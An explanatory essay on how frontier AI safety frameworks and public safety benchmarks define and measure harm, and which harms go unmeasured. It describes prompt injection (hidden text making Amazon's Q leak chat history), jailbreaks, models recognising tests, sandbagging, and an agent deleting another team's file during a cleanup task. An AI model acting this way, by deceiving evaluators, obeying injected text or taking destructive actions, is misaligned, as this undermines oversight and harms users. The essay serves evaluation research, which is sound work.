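# How evaluation frameworks for frontier AI define safety and security, and which harms they leave unmeasured

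## What safety, security and harm mean in AI evaluation

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, such as the current versions of Anthropic's Claude, OpenAI's GPT and Google's Gemini. They write text and software, answer questions, and increasingly carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves. Developers, governments, universities and independent organisations evaluate them. An evaluation is a systematic test of what a model can do, what it tends to do, or what effects it has when people use it.

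Many developers also publish a safety framework, a policy that lists which risks the company tests for and what it will do when a model reaches a capability threshold (a defined level of ability that calls for stronger safeguards). The first appeared in September 2023. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish one, and a California law now requires large developers to do so, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models.

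Evaluation results matter commercially as well as morally. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann, Galeev and more than 100 other contributors, 2026) notes that risk assessments help decide whether a company can deploy a system that cost billions of dollars. In practice, whoever writes the test therefore decides what "safe" means. A model can pass every test in its developer's framework while a parent or a hospital means something quite different by "safe".

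### Harm, hazard and risk

Harm is damage that has occurred, such as a death or a theft from a bank account. A hazard is a possible source of harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers argue that a system is safe, takes this definition from safety engineering, and the glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific review by over 100 experts, has nearly the same one. Risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be.

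A model's ability to explain how to grow a dangerous bacterium is a hazard. The size of the risk depends on how many people want to grow it, whether the explanation works in a real laboratory, what other obstacles they face, and how many people would die. Most tests measure the ability and little of the rest, so a framework's claims about "risk" often rest on measurements of hazard plus a good deal of judgement.

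*Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) criticizes writers on AI, who often use "hazard", "risk" and "threat" interchangeably even though "threat" comes from the security field. Even when the terms are used carefully, it can be hard to decide what counts as a hazard. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* raises the question of whether a badly specified goal is a hazard in any AI system, or only in a superintelligent one that schemes against its operators. The answer affects whether evaluators look for the problem in today's products.

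Definitions of risk also differ in whose losses they count. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) compares two international standards. ISO 31000, a general standard for organisations, defines risk as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, including good effects. ISO/IEC Guide 51, a product-safety guide, considers the probability and severity of harm to people. Under ISO 31000, an organisation can count a lost contract as a risk alongside an injury. Ziosi and colleagues prefer Guide 51 for frontier AI, which seems right when the question is who might be harmed.

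### Two ways to separate safety from security

Qi, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security*, distinguish safety from security by what each protects. Safety work tries to prevent a system from harming the world around it, while security work protects the system itself from people who want to damage or exploit it. They add that safety research has mostly dealt with accidents and security research with adversaries.

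Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, define safety as avoiding unintended harmful outcomes and security as withstanding intentional attacks on a system's data, algorithms or operations. They illustrate the difference with a message from Alice to Bob. If noise on the line might corrupt the message, Alice can attach a checksum, a short number computed from the text, and Bob can recompute it to see whether anything changed. An adversary could alter the text and attach a new checksum, so to guard against one Alice needs a code that depends on a secret key. Noise and an adversary may leave Bob with the same wrong message, but they require very different defences.

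The difference also changes how testers measure results. Qi and colleagues point out that a fault that occurs by accident once in a million uses may occur every time for an attacker who can trigger it deliberately. Safety testers therefore tend to report average rates, while security testers look for the worst case and discount a defence after a single successful attack. If a filter stopped 99 of 100 harmful replies, safety testers could correctly call it a large improvement even though security testers, also correctly, would call it broken.

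Two examples put the definitions under strain.

In the first case, a user asks an assistant to summarise a document in which a stranger has hidden instructions for the model. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Qi and colleagues cite a 2024 demonstration in which hidden text made Amazon's business assistant, Q, produce links that sent the user's chat history to an attacker once the user clicked. Prompt injection is a security problem if the criterion is intent, because an adversary planned it, but it is at least partly a safety problem if the criterion is who gets hurt, because the victim is an ordinary user. Lin and colleagues sensibly describe it as a security breach that can lead to a safety failure. However, a safety test that contains only honest requests from honest users does not cover this case.

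In the second example, a user openly asks for help with a weapon and the model gives it. The user is malicious but has not attacked the model, and its data and weights are intact, so the case does not quite fit the definition of security as resistance to attacks on the system. The user also intended the harm, so the case fits the definition of safety as avoiding unintended harm only if "unintended" means unintended by the developer, which is the natural reading. Lin and colleagues place misuse, meaning harm by a person who uses a model for a harmful purpose, at the intersection of safety and security. Qi and colleagues treat preventing misuse as a safety aim that needs security methods. Developers can train a model to refuse the plain request, but a determined person will rephrase it, and developers then need to defend the refusal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* includes malicious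 use among the risks it covers, alongside malfunctions and wider effects on society.

A jailbreak, a prompt that gets around a model's refusals, can count as almost harmless in terms of safety and still be a complete security failure. Critics of jailbreak research say that the bomb-making advice researchers extract is too naive to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail still failed, and that it may one day have to protect a more capable model.

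These disputes matter because funding and rules follow the definitions, which can leave a class of harm for someone else to address. Qi and colleagues report that a US National Science Foundation programme on safe learning systems excluded research on defending them against adversaries. The US medical-device regulator already had a risk-management framework for safety, but in 2014 it still had to issue separate guidance so that manufacturers would consider cybersecurity.

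### The instruments

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts tests by both method and purpose in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The same test can therefore be a benchmark by method and a capability test by purpose.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. One well-known example uses software tasks that take human professionals from seconds to hours, and measures the longest tasks, by human completion time, that a model can complete reliably. Benchmarks are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare across models. They become less informative as scores approach the maximum or developers learn to game them. A separate problem is construct validity, which is whether a score reflects the quality named in the benchmark's title.

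In red-teaming, people or programs try to make a model behave harmfully. The *Singapore Consensus* describes a large public competition that produced over 60,000 successful attacks on the guardrails of 19 AI products. Red-teaming is good at finding failures nobody had listed, but it is much less useful for estimating how often an ordinary user would run into them.

A capability test measures how much a model could do without safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum calls this a maximal capability evaluation and places it before the developer adds safeguards. Testers might take a version of the model that does not refuse requests, give it programming tools and a flawed piece of software, and see whether it can write a working attack. They run a safeguard test once the safeguards are in place, for example to check whether the finished product still gives out information that would help someone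 create a new pathogen. A good result on the safeguard test gives no assurance against a thief who steals the weights (the numbers that make up the model) and removes the safeguards.

Researchers can run an uplift study to estimate how much more people can do with a model than without it. In the Forum's example, one group has access to a model and another has only web search. Both groups attempt steps of a laboratory protocol that would be needed to make a pathogen, and the difference between their results is the estimated uplift.

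The Forum's taxonomy stops at release. Monitoring after release uses company usage data, incident reports or public discussion to track what happens among real users. In one study cited by the *Singapore Consensus*, posts on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT showed a sharp rise in talk of emotional dependence nearly six months before mainstream journalists reported it. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) plots monthly media reports of AI incidents from an OECD monitor and finds an overall rise up to August 2026. This count depends on press attention as well as harm, so it is a poor measure of how much harm occurred. It can still reveal problems no one thought to test for, but only after someone has reported them.

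### From a worry to a number

Six steps lead from the concern that AI might help someone start an epidemic to a score that stops a release, and a harm can be left out at any of them.

1. The concept. Somebody has to choose this worry over others. Ziosi and colleagues observe that this planning stage settles which impacts get emphasis and which stakeholders have a say.
2. The definition. OpenAI's framework, in the version METR compared, sets its "High" biological threshold at meaningful help for novices in creating known threats, relative to the tools available in 2021. Its "Critical" threshold covers experts who develop dangerous new threats, and models that can carry out the whole process through connected equipment. Neither names help for an expert with a known threat, which had been enough for a "medium" rating under OpenAI's earlier scheme.
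3. The test items. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic used trials with novices, tasks in acquiring pathogens, and a public set of biology questions. Written questions cannot show whether a reader could carry out the steps with real equipment, and questions in English cannot show whether a refusal holds in another language.
4. The scoring rule. Testers may allow one attempt or twenty, and report the average or the best. An attacker usually needs only one success.
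5. The threshold. G42, a technology company in Abu Dhabi, presumes that its model is below a threshold if it scores lower on relevant open benchmarks than another organisation's model that testers have already cleared. A model that is weak on those benchmarks but unusually good at something hazardous would slip through.
6. The decision. A person with authority has to act on the result. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), an advocacy nonprofit's grading of nine companies by a panel of seven experts, one recommendation is that OpenAI should remove its leadership's power to override the company's internal Safety Advisory Group.

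The early links are harder to check from outside. A journalist or regulator can ask about a bad score that a company ignored, if the score still exists, but there is no score to ask about when nobody chose to evaluate a concern.

### What a failed attempt proves

Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that tests can set a lower bound on a model's ability (it can do at least this much) but never an upper bound. If a model fails to break into a practice server, for example, testers learn only that it failed with the instructions, tools and time they gave it.

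Their main example comes from cybersecurity. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of buffer overflows, programming errors in which software writes past the end of its allotted memory. Google's Project Naptime then gave the same model better scaffolding, the surrounding software that supplies tools and organises the work. Its success rate rose to 71% on a single attempt and 100% with several. The model itself had not changed, so the lesson still applies even though GPT-4 Turbo is now old.

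A model may also behave differently because it recognises a test. The *Singapore Consensus* reports that when Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Claude 4.6, the model said it was being evaluated so often that Apollo concluded its tests could not provide reliable evidence of alignment. Deliberate underperformance, which researchers call sandbagging, would be worse because the score would look normal.

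This undermines testing for misuse less than it might seem. Barnett and Thiergart concede that testers of misuse only have to be better than the attackers at drawing out dangerous abilities. If specialists who can retrain a version that never refuses cannot get useful help with an attack, an amateur with the public product probably can't either. The Frontier Model Forum recommends testing with a particular kind of attacker in mind for this reason, rather than one with unlimited resources. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that present tests meet even this standard. The reasoning is also weaker once anyone can download the model, because attackers then work with the same material as the testers, and it helps little with a model that acts on its own and might use abilities no tester found. A failed attempt to draw out an ability is some evidence that the model lacks it, but how much depends on who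 tried and how hard.

OpenAI's framework treats any one-time attempt to draw out a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use.

### Four senses of "unmeasured"

People who call a harm unmeasured may mean any of four things, and the remedies differ.

Sometimes a harm goes unmeasured simply because nobody has tested for it. According to the *Singapore Consensus*, audits of organisational safety are uncommon in AI. Such an audit might check whether a company that finds worrying behaviour in its own model reports it or plays it down. Other industries have long run audits of this kind, so the obstacle is mostly a lack of will and money.

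A developer may also have tested for a harm and kept the result private. Under the version of Anthropic's policy that METR compared, the company promised public summaries without sensitive details, while a subset of staff received minimally redacted reports. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a full account of a pathogen test could help an attacker. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that developers also have commercial incentives to keep important information proprietary. Outsiders often cannot tell whether a test went unpublished or never took place. For example, the Future of Life Institute found no data from xAI, the developer of Grok, on whether its models can automate AI research, and xAI had not answered the institute's survey.

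A developer may also test for a harm without tying the result to any decision. The institute's reviewers make this criticism of xAI too. Its framework contains thresholds, but they found no procedure connecting a breach to whether the company deploys the model. Fixing this would require a rule about what follows from a bad result, rather than more tests.

Finally, present methods cannot reliably assess some harms. Barnett and Thiergart include those that depend on a model's propensities, meaning what it would tend to do in novel situations where it could cause harm. Researchers can build a honeypot, a staged opportunity for the model to misbehave when it appears to be unobserved. If the model misbehaves, they have found a problem, but if it doesn't, it may be well behaved or may have recognized the test, and no established method reliably distinguishes the two.

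### What the frameworks have in common

METR's comparison covers the twelve frameworks that were public in December 2025. It counts nine elements:

| Element | Frameworks with it, of 12 |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Protection of model weights against theft | 11 |
| Safeguards on deployed models | 12 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
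| Commitment to draw out a model's full abilities in tests | 7 |
| Schedule for evaluations | 9 |
| Oversight and accountability | 12 |
| Process for updating the policy | 12 |

Only seven of the twelve contain a commitment on drawing out full abilities, and without that a reassuring test result is weakest.

The frameworks also cover similar dangers. Most list biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and some add persuasion or models that deceive their developers. Cohere and NVIDIA are unusual in listing unlawful discrimination. The frameworks describe biological weapons and cyberattacks mainly as misuse, which means that much of what they call *safety* concerns adversaries. Some critics go further and argue that such frameworks deliver security instead of safety.

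Companies also disagree about how exact a threshold should be. Microsoft defends qualitative thresholds because they leave flexibility while the risks are still being understood. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers want measurable thresholds, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks for measurable risk tiers. Microsoft has a point that a precise number can give false comfort when the test behind it is poor. But a company can reinterpret a qualitative threshold after seeing the results, and outsiders will struggle to show that it did.

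Parts of METR's table are already out of date. It used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's index *Published company policies* now lists five later versions, from 3.0 in February 2026 to 3.4. The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached a danger line, in some cases by making a pause depend on what competitors do. The table's two rows on halting therefore describe promises that these developers have since loosened. The institute also urged Mistral, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud, none of which are among METR's twelve, to publish full frameworks.

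## Public safety benchmarks and what their scores measure

A public safety benchmark usually consists of a few hundred prompts and a rule for scoring each reply. Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, note that developers cite the results in system cards (the documents that report a model's tests at release) and that independent auditors use them when advising on deployment. Anyone with access to a model can also run many of these tests, which is rarely true of the tests behind a company's capability thresholds.

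OR-Bench tests whether models refuse too much. The demonstration version in Stanford AIMS Lab's *OR-Bench* has one set of toxic prompts and one set of prompts that are sensitive but harmless. A program searches each reply for standard refusal phrases. On the toxic set, a model gets 1 for refusing and 0 for answering, and the scoring is reversed on the harmless set. A reply that apologized and then gave the dangerous instructions could well count as a refusal. The score does not measure whether the instructions would work or hurt anyone.

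The harmless requests are included because a model that refused everything would otherwise get a perfect score. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), which introduced a safety index on 1 December 2026, averages the refusal rate on harmful requests with the compliance rate on harmless ones, giving refusals more weight. That weight reflects a judgement about how much inconvenience to honest users is acceptable to prevent one harmful answer, and a hospital and a game studio might reasonably choose different weights.

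### What 210 benchmarks cover

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviews 210 safety benchmarks. One author classified each benchmark, a second checked the classifications, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The paper advises readers to treat the exact counts as indicative. To describe coverage, it uses a grid from risk management that sorts risks by whether evaluators are aware of them and whether anyone understands them.

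| Kind of risk | Meaning | Example | Benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Evaluators look for the risk and understand it | Toxic replies to a fixed list of prompts | 170 |
| Known unknowns | Evaluators expect the risk but not its exact form | New kinds of jailbreak | 33 |
| Unknown knowns | Other researchers understand the risk, but safety evaluators overlook it | Failures on data unlike the training data | 5 |
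| Unknown unknowns | Nobody foresaw the risk | Herd behaviour among interacting models | 2 |

The two omissions in the last row are easier to excuse, because it is hard to write a fixed task for a problem nobody has thought of. Red-teaming and monitoring after release are better suited to finding such problems. The five omissions in the row above are harder to excuse, because the knowledge already exists. Machine-learning researchers have studied for years how models fail on unfamiliar data, and some groups of people are known to suffer more than others from the same error. Safety evaluators have mostly not turned either finding into tests.

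Only 72 of the 210 benchmarks come with a statement of the risks they leave out. Adding one to the rest would take little work and would help a buyer more than reporting scores to another decimal place.

Of the benchmarks in the review, 166 (79%) give the proportion of replies that pass or fail as their main or only result, so an insult and a usable recipe for a nerve agent can each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and the designers gave a principled reason for the levels, such as earlier research or an industry standard, in just 14 of those. Other designers relied on their own judgement or asked a language model to assign the grades.

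A further 68% consist of a single, isolated question and answer. This format is adequate for testing whether a model will explain how to pick a lock, but poor for finding harms that build up over weeks of conversation, such as emotional dependence, or harms that an agent causes at the fortieth step of a task. These designs also cannot measure uplift.

### From refusal rates to exposure

A refusal rate contains no information about how often people make the request. Yu and colleagues propose a correction:

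calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × prevalence

The first factor is the share of a benchmark's harmful prompts that the model fails to refuse. The second factor, prevalence, is the share of real queries that fall in the same category, measured in WildChat, a collection of about a million logged exchanges between users and chatbots. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the share of all queries that end in a harmful answer of that kind. The worked example uses refusal rates from a benchmark called AIR 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, a model from March 2024, so the numbers illustrate the method but don't measure current models.

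| Category | Refusal rate as printed | Prevalence | Recomputed result | Result as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 0.978 | 0.0005 | 0.000011 | 0.00001 |
| Hate and toxicity | 0.951 | 0.0014 | 0.000069 | 0.00007 |
| Violence and extremism | 0.806 | 0.0079 | 0.0015 | 0.0115 |
| Sexual content | 0.848 | 0.0593 | 0.0090 | 0.0012 |

The last two printed results do not follow from the inputs beside them, which give about 0.0015 and 0.0090. According to the paper's appendix, the main table swaps the refusal rates for violence and sexual content, along with their results. Claude 3 Haiku refused 84.8% of the prompts about violence and 80.6% of the sexual ones, so the correct figures are 0.0012 for violence and 0.0115 for sexual content. Sexual content is therefore the largest exposure, at nearly ten times the figure for violence, although the main table shows violence as the largest.

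With the corrected figures, roughly one query in 87 would get a sexual answer that the model should have refused to give, compared with about one in 90,000 for self-harm. These rates differ about a thousandfold, even though the model refused 81% of the sexual prompts and 98% of the self-harm prompts. The estimate is rough because it assumes that the model refuses real users as often as it refuses the benchmark's prompts, and Yu and colleagues acknowledge that WildChat is a biased sample. If either input were off by a factor of two or three, most of the gap would remain.

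The formula still omits severity. One bad answer about self-harm can cost a life, and a thousand unwanted erotic stories may do less damage than that. Yu and colleagues therefore add severity as a third factor in a second example, which estimates what copyright violations might cost a chatbot platform. They multiply five numbers:

- GPT-4 Turbo's failure rate on jailbreak prompts about copyright, 0.6%
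- the share of queries that look like jailbreaks, about 1%
- the chance that an infringement leads to a lawsuit, about 0.2%
- queries a year on a medium-sized platform, about 3.65 million
- a typical damages award, $31,591

The product is about $14,000 a year, rounded to $10,000. Some of the inputs are very rough. The 1% covers jailbreaks on every subject, because nobody has a figure for copyright alone, and awards are so unequal that the average must be well above the typical one. The sum also measures what the platform might pay rather than what the injured authors lose. With a 0.2% chance of a lawsuit, most of them would receive nothing. Money is a convenient unit of severity mainly where courts have already assigned a dollar value to the harm.

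In a third example, the same researchers tested chatbots on mental-health scenarios involving American teenagers and weighted the failures by severity and estimated use. For scenarios about suicide attempts that result in injury, the estimated burden for GPT-5.6 Sol was about 14 times that for Claude Sonnet 5, although both models fell below the standard for a good reply in 12.5% of cases. The burden differs because the researchers assigned 59% of use to ChatGPT and 3% to Claude. Per interaction, the estimated burden is about one and a half times as high for Claude. A public-health official deciding where to intervene first needs the total burden, but that figure could easily mislead a parent choosing between the two products, who needs the failure rate.

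Security researchers have made more progress on grading severity. Ferreira (2026) reports in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* that the Frontier Model Forum has proposed a rating system for jailbreaks like the one security teams use for software flaws. It grades a jailbreak by the capability it gives an attacker, its scope and how easy it is to deploy. A jailbreak that elicits rude jokes would no longer count the same as one that elicits help with malware.

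### The same answers under different judges

Two benchmarks may disagree about a model because their prompts differ or because they score replies differently. To separate these causes, Khan and Hadfield-Menell took five benchmarks whose designers had all drawn their categories of harm from the usage policies of major AI providers, and split each into its prompts and its scorer. The scorer includes the judge model, its instructions and the cut-off for calling a reply unsafe. They then tested all 25 combinations of prompts and scorer on 13 open models. Each model answered each prompt once, and all five scorers judged that same answer, so any disagreement between scorers came from the judging and not from differences in the replies.

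The scorers disagreed widely about the same answers. On prompts from the ForbiddenQuestions benchmark, the share of answers rated unsafe was 97% under the benchmark's own scorer, about 45% under StrongREJECT's, 35% under HarmEval's, 29% under HEx-PHI's and 12% under JailbreakBench's. These scorers have different standards of evidence. ForbiddenQuestions counts nearly any answer as unsafe, HarmEval counts anything that raises an ethical concern, and JailbreakBench requires specific harmful detail.

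Across the whole experiment, the unsafe rate had a median standard deviation of 0.155 when the scorer changed and the prompts stayed fixed, compared with 0.099 when the prompts changed and the scorer stayed fixed. The scorer mattered more for 8 of the 13 models, which Khan and Hadfield-Menell fairly call suggestive, given the sample size. They did not separate the effects of the judge model, its instructions and its cut-off, so a designer cannot tell from these results which to fix first.

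Rankings were most stable at the top and bottom. Google's Gemma 2 stayed among the three safest models under every combination compared, and two models whose makers had removed their tendency to refuse stayed among the four least safe. In the middle, a model that its makers had adapted for finance moved across nine of the thirteen positions. Leading commercial models probably resemble the middle group more than the extremes, since they all refuse most plainly harmful requests. A difference of a few points between two of them on one benchmark is therefore a weak reason to choose one over the other.

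Khan and Hadfield-Menell also checked construct validity, using a test that the psychologists Campbell and Fiske devised in 1959. Two benchmarks that both measure privacy should rank models similarly on it. Their privacy rankings should also match each other more closely than either matches the same benchmark's ranking on an unrelated category, such as malware. Otherwise, the scores depend more on the choice of benchmark than on the harm they are supposed to measure.

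A category passed if its scores correlated more strongly between benchmarks than with other categories within a benchmark. Fraud passed narrowly, at 0.84 against 0.81. Adult content, physical harm and economic harm also passed, by less than 0.01. Privacy (0.29 against 0.69), political campaigning (0.37 against 0.76) and the combined category of hate, harassment and violence (0.39 against 0.72) failed by wide margins. Scorers disagreed most on borderline prompts. For example, if a model explained how companies use surveillance cameras to collect private information, some scorers would penalise the explanation, while others would call it unsafe only if it included step-by-step instructions.

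*Automated Safety Evaluations Across 20 Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models averaged 95.7% on misinformation and 24.3% on privacy and impersonation. This gap is a good reason to report the categories separately rather than as one average. But the low figure may partly reflect the test's strict definition of privacy, and another test might well rank the same models differently.

### Safety scores that track capability

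A safety score can also measure general capability instead of safety. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) suspected that many safety scores rose simply because models were becoming more capable in general. They defined safetywashing as presenting general capability improvements as progress on safety.

"Safetywashing" compares how models rank on safety benchmarks with how they rank on general capability. To measure capability, it uses the scores of a few dozen models on ordinary tests of knowledge, mathematics and reasoning. Principal component analysis, a standard statistical method, finds the single direction along which the models' scores differ most, and each model's position along it is its capability score. For chat models, this score accounts for about 71% of the variation in the test results. Two benchmarks of "alignment with human preferences", MT-Bench and Chatbot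 Arena, have correlations of 79% and 62% with capability. Capability tests correlate with one another at 67.5% on average, so these two benchmarks track capability about as closely as another capability test would.

Both of those benchmarks give higher scores to answers that people like, and people like competent answers, so the result is unsurprising. It mattered in 2024 because developers and researchers described work on such scores as safety research. A test with a high correlation can still be useful, because a more capable model may cause fewer accidents, and a hospital benefits from that whatever the cause. But the score cannot show that the developer did anything for safety beyond training a bigger model. Ren and colleagues also warn that a low correlation does not prove that a benchmark is good.

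Later work shows that a safety benchmark's correlation with general capability can depend on how it is scored. In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) ran four safety benchmarks for AI agents on up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of them, R-Judge, asks a model to label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. When the researchers scored the models' labels on both kinds of record, the correlation between those scores and scores on a general knowledge test was 0.71. When they scored only the labels on safe records, the correlation was 0.16.

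They also found that answering "unsafe" every time earns a higher official score on R-Judge than some models get. The score, F1, combines the share of unsafe records a model catches with the share of its "unsafe" answers that are correct, and it gives no direct credit for recognising a safe record. About 52.7% of the records are unsafe, so a program that always answered "unsafe" would catch all of them and be right 52.7% of the time, for a score of 2 × 0.527 / 1.527, or 0.69. Five of the 21 models scored lower than that, although all five could tell safe from unsafe records to some degree.

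AgentHarm, another of the four, has nearly the opposite problem to safetywashing. It measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, so an agent that tries to commit fraud and fails counts as safe. Llama 3.1 8B, a small and fairly weak model, had the highest AgentHarm safety score (0.89) of the 18 models that completed three of the benchmarks. It also correctly recognised only 4% of the safe records in R-Judge, the worst result in the group. Some of its apparent safety on AgentHarm may come from incompetence, and that part would disappear as models improved.

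Wang and colleagues also found that, across seven models, doing well on AgentHarm seemed to go with doing badly at recognising safe records (a correlation of −0.64), but the relationship vanished with 18 models (+0.02). Many claims about what safety scores measure, including some of theirs, rest on similarly small panels of models and deserve the same suspicion. Their best evidence that two safety tests measure something in common is a correlation of 0.72 between AgentHarm and a separate jailbreak test, after adjusting for general knowledge. Both tests concern compliance with harmful requests, so the correlation is a good sign that they measure that construct, but it isn't evidence about safety in general.

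### Languages and places outside the test

*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (Gaikwad, 2026) argues that small teams in a few countries write most of the standard benchmarks in English, with American or British law and Western institutions in mind, so the harms these benchmarks miss cluster in other languages and places. In Gaikwad's view, automated red-teaming does not solve this, because searching a list of harms faster and more thoroughly does not reveal which harms the list omits.

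Gaikwad supports the argument with two analogies. In cryptography, academics spent about two decades testing the mathematics of their systems. In 1993 Ross Anderson surveyed fraud against cash machines and found that almost none of it involved broken mathematics, because criminals had exploited faulty implementations, bad installation and careless staff. New kinds of attack followed, such as working out a secret key from how long a device takes to calculate. Gaikwad attributes these attacks to people outside the original community, and concludes that AI evaluation needs outsiders too.

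The first half of this analogy is sound, since the proofs were correct but addressed the wrong problem. The second half is doubtful, because the field's own institutions took up the new ideas quickly. CRYPTO published Paul Kocher's timing attack, and EUROCRYPT published an attack by Dan Boneh and his co-authors that works by provoking hardware errors. Both are among the main conferences of academic cryptography. Anderson found the problem by studying real frauds, which is at least as good an argument for collecting incident reports as for recruiting different evaluators.

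The medical examples fit better, because each involves an identifiable group that testers left out. From 1977 to 1993, the US Food and Drug Administration kept women who could become pregnant out of most early drug trials, so doctors had dosage data mainly from men. Manufacturers calibrated pulse oximeters, which estimate blood oxygen through the skin, mostly on light-skinned people. A 2020 study found that the devices missed dangerously low oxygen nearly three times as often in Black patients as in white ones. Other researchers had documented the effect in 2005, but that had not led to a fix. So even a published measurement may change nothing until someone has to act on it, as drug companies eventually had to under the FDA's 1993 guideline.

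An AI safety score can be harder to check than a medical measurement. Anyone can check an oximeter against a blood sample, which gives the patient's true oxygen level, but there is no such reference for whether an answer about politics or religion is harmful in a particular country. People who live there will often disagree about that.

In a small experiment, Gaikwad also used software to translate 100 prompts from HarmBench, a standard English benchmark, into Hindi, Swahili, Bengali, Yoruba and Tagalog, then gave Llama 3.1 8B the prompts in all six languages. A second model labelled the replies. Gaikwad then discarded the 25 copyright prompts because Llama could reproduce English song lyrics but could not write fluent lyrics in Yoruba, so its "safe" replies in Yoruba showed only a lack of ability. On the remaining 75 prompts, Llama gave no unsafe replies in English and between 5 and 8 in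 each of the other languages, for a total of 35 out of 375 across those five languages.

Gaikwad's statistical test wrongly treats those 375 replies as independent, since the same 75 prompts recur in each language. The result survives a stricter check that compares each English prompt with its own translation. All eight differences between English and Swahili point the same way, which would happen by chance about once in 256 times if language made no difference. The five differences between English and Tagalog also all point the same way, which would happen about once in 32 times. The labelling is a greater weakness, because no Yoruba speaker checked the Yoruba replies and the judging model may make more mistakes in that language.

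The experiment is also narrower than Gaikwad's argument. It translated an English list of harms and found that refusals carry over imperfectly to other languages, but it did not find any harm missing from the list. An automated procedure found the gap in about two hours on a laptop, once a person had decided to test Yoruba. This suggests that testing is limited mainly by decisions about where to look, which is a more modest and more convincing version of Gaikwad's claim. UbuntuGuard, a benchmark that Gaikwad cites, comes closer to testing the full claim because 155 African experts in various fields wrote its queries instead of translating existing ones.

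Gaikwad accepts that it helps when developers patch such gaps as users report them, and notes that researchers in 2023 jailbroke GPT-4 in 79% of attempts using less common languages. The two experiments used different models and methods, so the apparent improvement is hard to interpret. Patching also depends on reports, and incident databases draw mostly on English-language news. Gaikwad says any of three findings would refute the argument: automated attackers find local harms as often as local evaluators do, the harms that evaluations miss are scattered at random across languages, or reporting systems pick up non-English harms as fast as English ones. The first comparison would be the most informative, but nobody seems to have run it.

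### What a current tracker lists

Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the security company launched in early December 2026, avoids several of these faults. The company's researchers write the tests themselves, run new models on them as they come out, and keep the test items private so that developers cannot train on them. At launch the tracker had 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. It lists nine risk areas:

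- catastrophic risks: chemical, biological, harmful manipulation and loss of control
- general risks: security, data protection, harmful content, human–AI interaction and bias

The list is broad for the field and includes manipulation and bias, which many developers' frameworks leave out. None of the nine areas covers effects on employment or the environment, which would be hard to measure by prompting a model. Coverage also varies between models, with 16 results for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8 for Google's Gemini 4 Neon, which was released a day later.

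A benchmark can test something much narrower than its category name suggests. Gray Swan's loss-of-control category includes a benchmark of how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the benchmark uses 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of software files deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. Such bad behaviour is well worth measuring, but it is very different from people being unable to correct or shut down an AI system, and a low cheating rate is only indirect evidence about that risk.

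The weapons figures also need careful reading, because a low success rate per attempt offers little reassurance against a persistent attacker. Gray Swan reports that a single attempt to get past safeguards against chemical misuse has a 1.4% chance of success on GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance on Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 50 tries on the first model and 12 on the second. These counts are only illustrative, since real attackers learn between attempts and some requests may never work.

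Artificial Analysis chose a narrower scope for its safety index. The risk taxonomy it published with the index, which Gray Swan supported, has five areas that nearly match Gray Swan's general ones. But the first version of the index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns. It deliberately omits bias, manipulation and ideological preference, where the right answer is a matter of judgement, and data privacy, where it depends heavily on context. This decision is defensible because Khan and Hadfield-Menell found that privacy and political campaigning are among the categories on which existing benchmarks agree least. However, a company can top the "safety index" without anyone having checked whether its model discriminates. Artificial Analysis explains this limitation openly and plans to expand the index, but people who read only the leaderboard may not see that explanation.

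### The case for benchmarks

Even severe critics of benchmarks mostly want better ones, partly because buyers can hardly compare results when each company chooses its own tests and settings. *AI Safety Newsletter #66*, from the nonprofit Center for AI Safety, describes a dashboard for which the center's staff run every model themselves on the same six tests of high-risk behaviour. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), from the safety research organisation FAR.AI, reports a similar exercise, which tested four models in the same way and estimated what an attacker would have to spend to get reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attacks, but Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for less than $300. The difference is large enough to act on, and a price is easier to interpret than a percentage of prompts.

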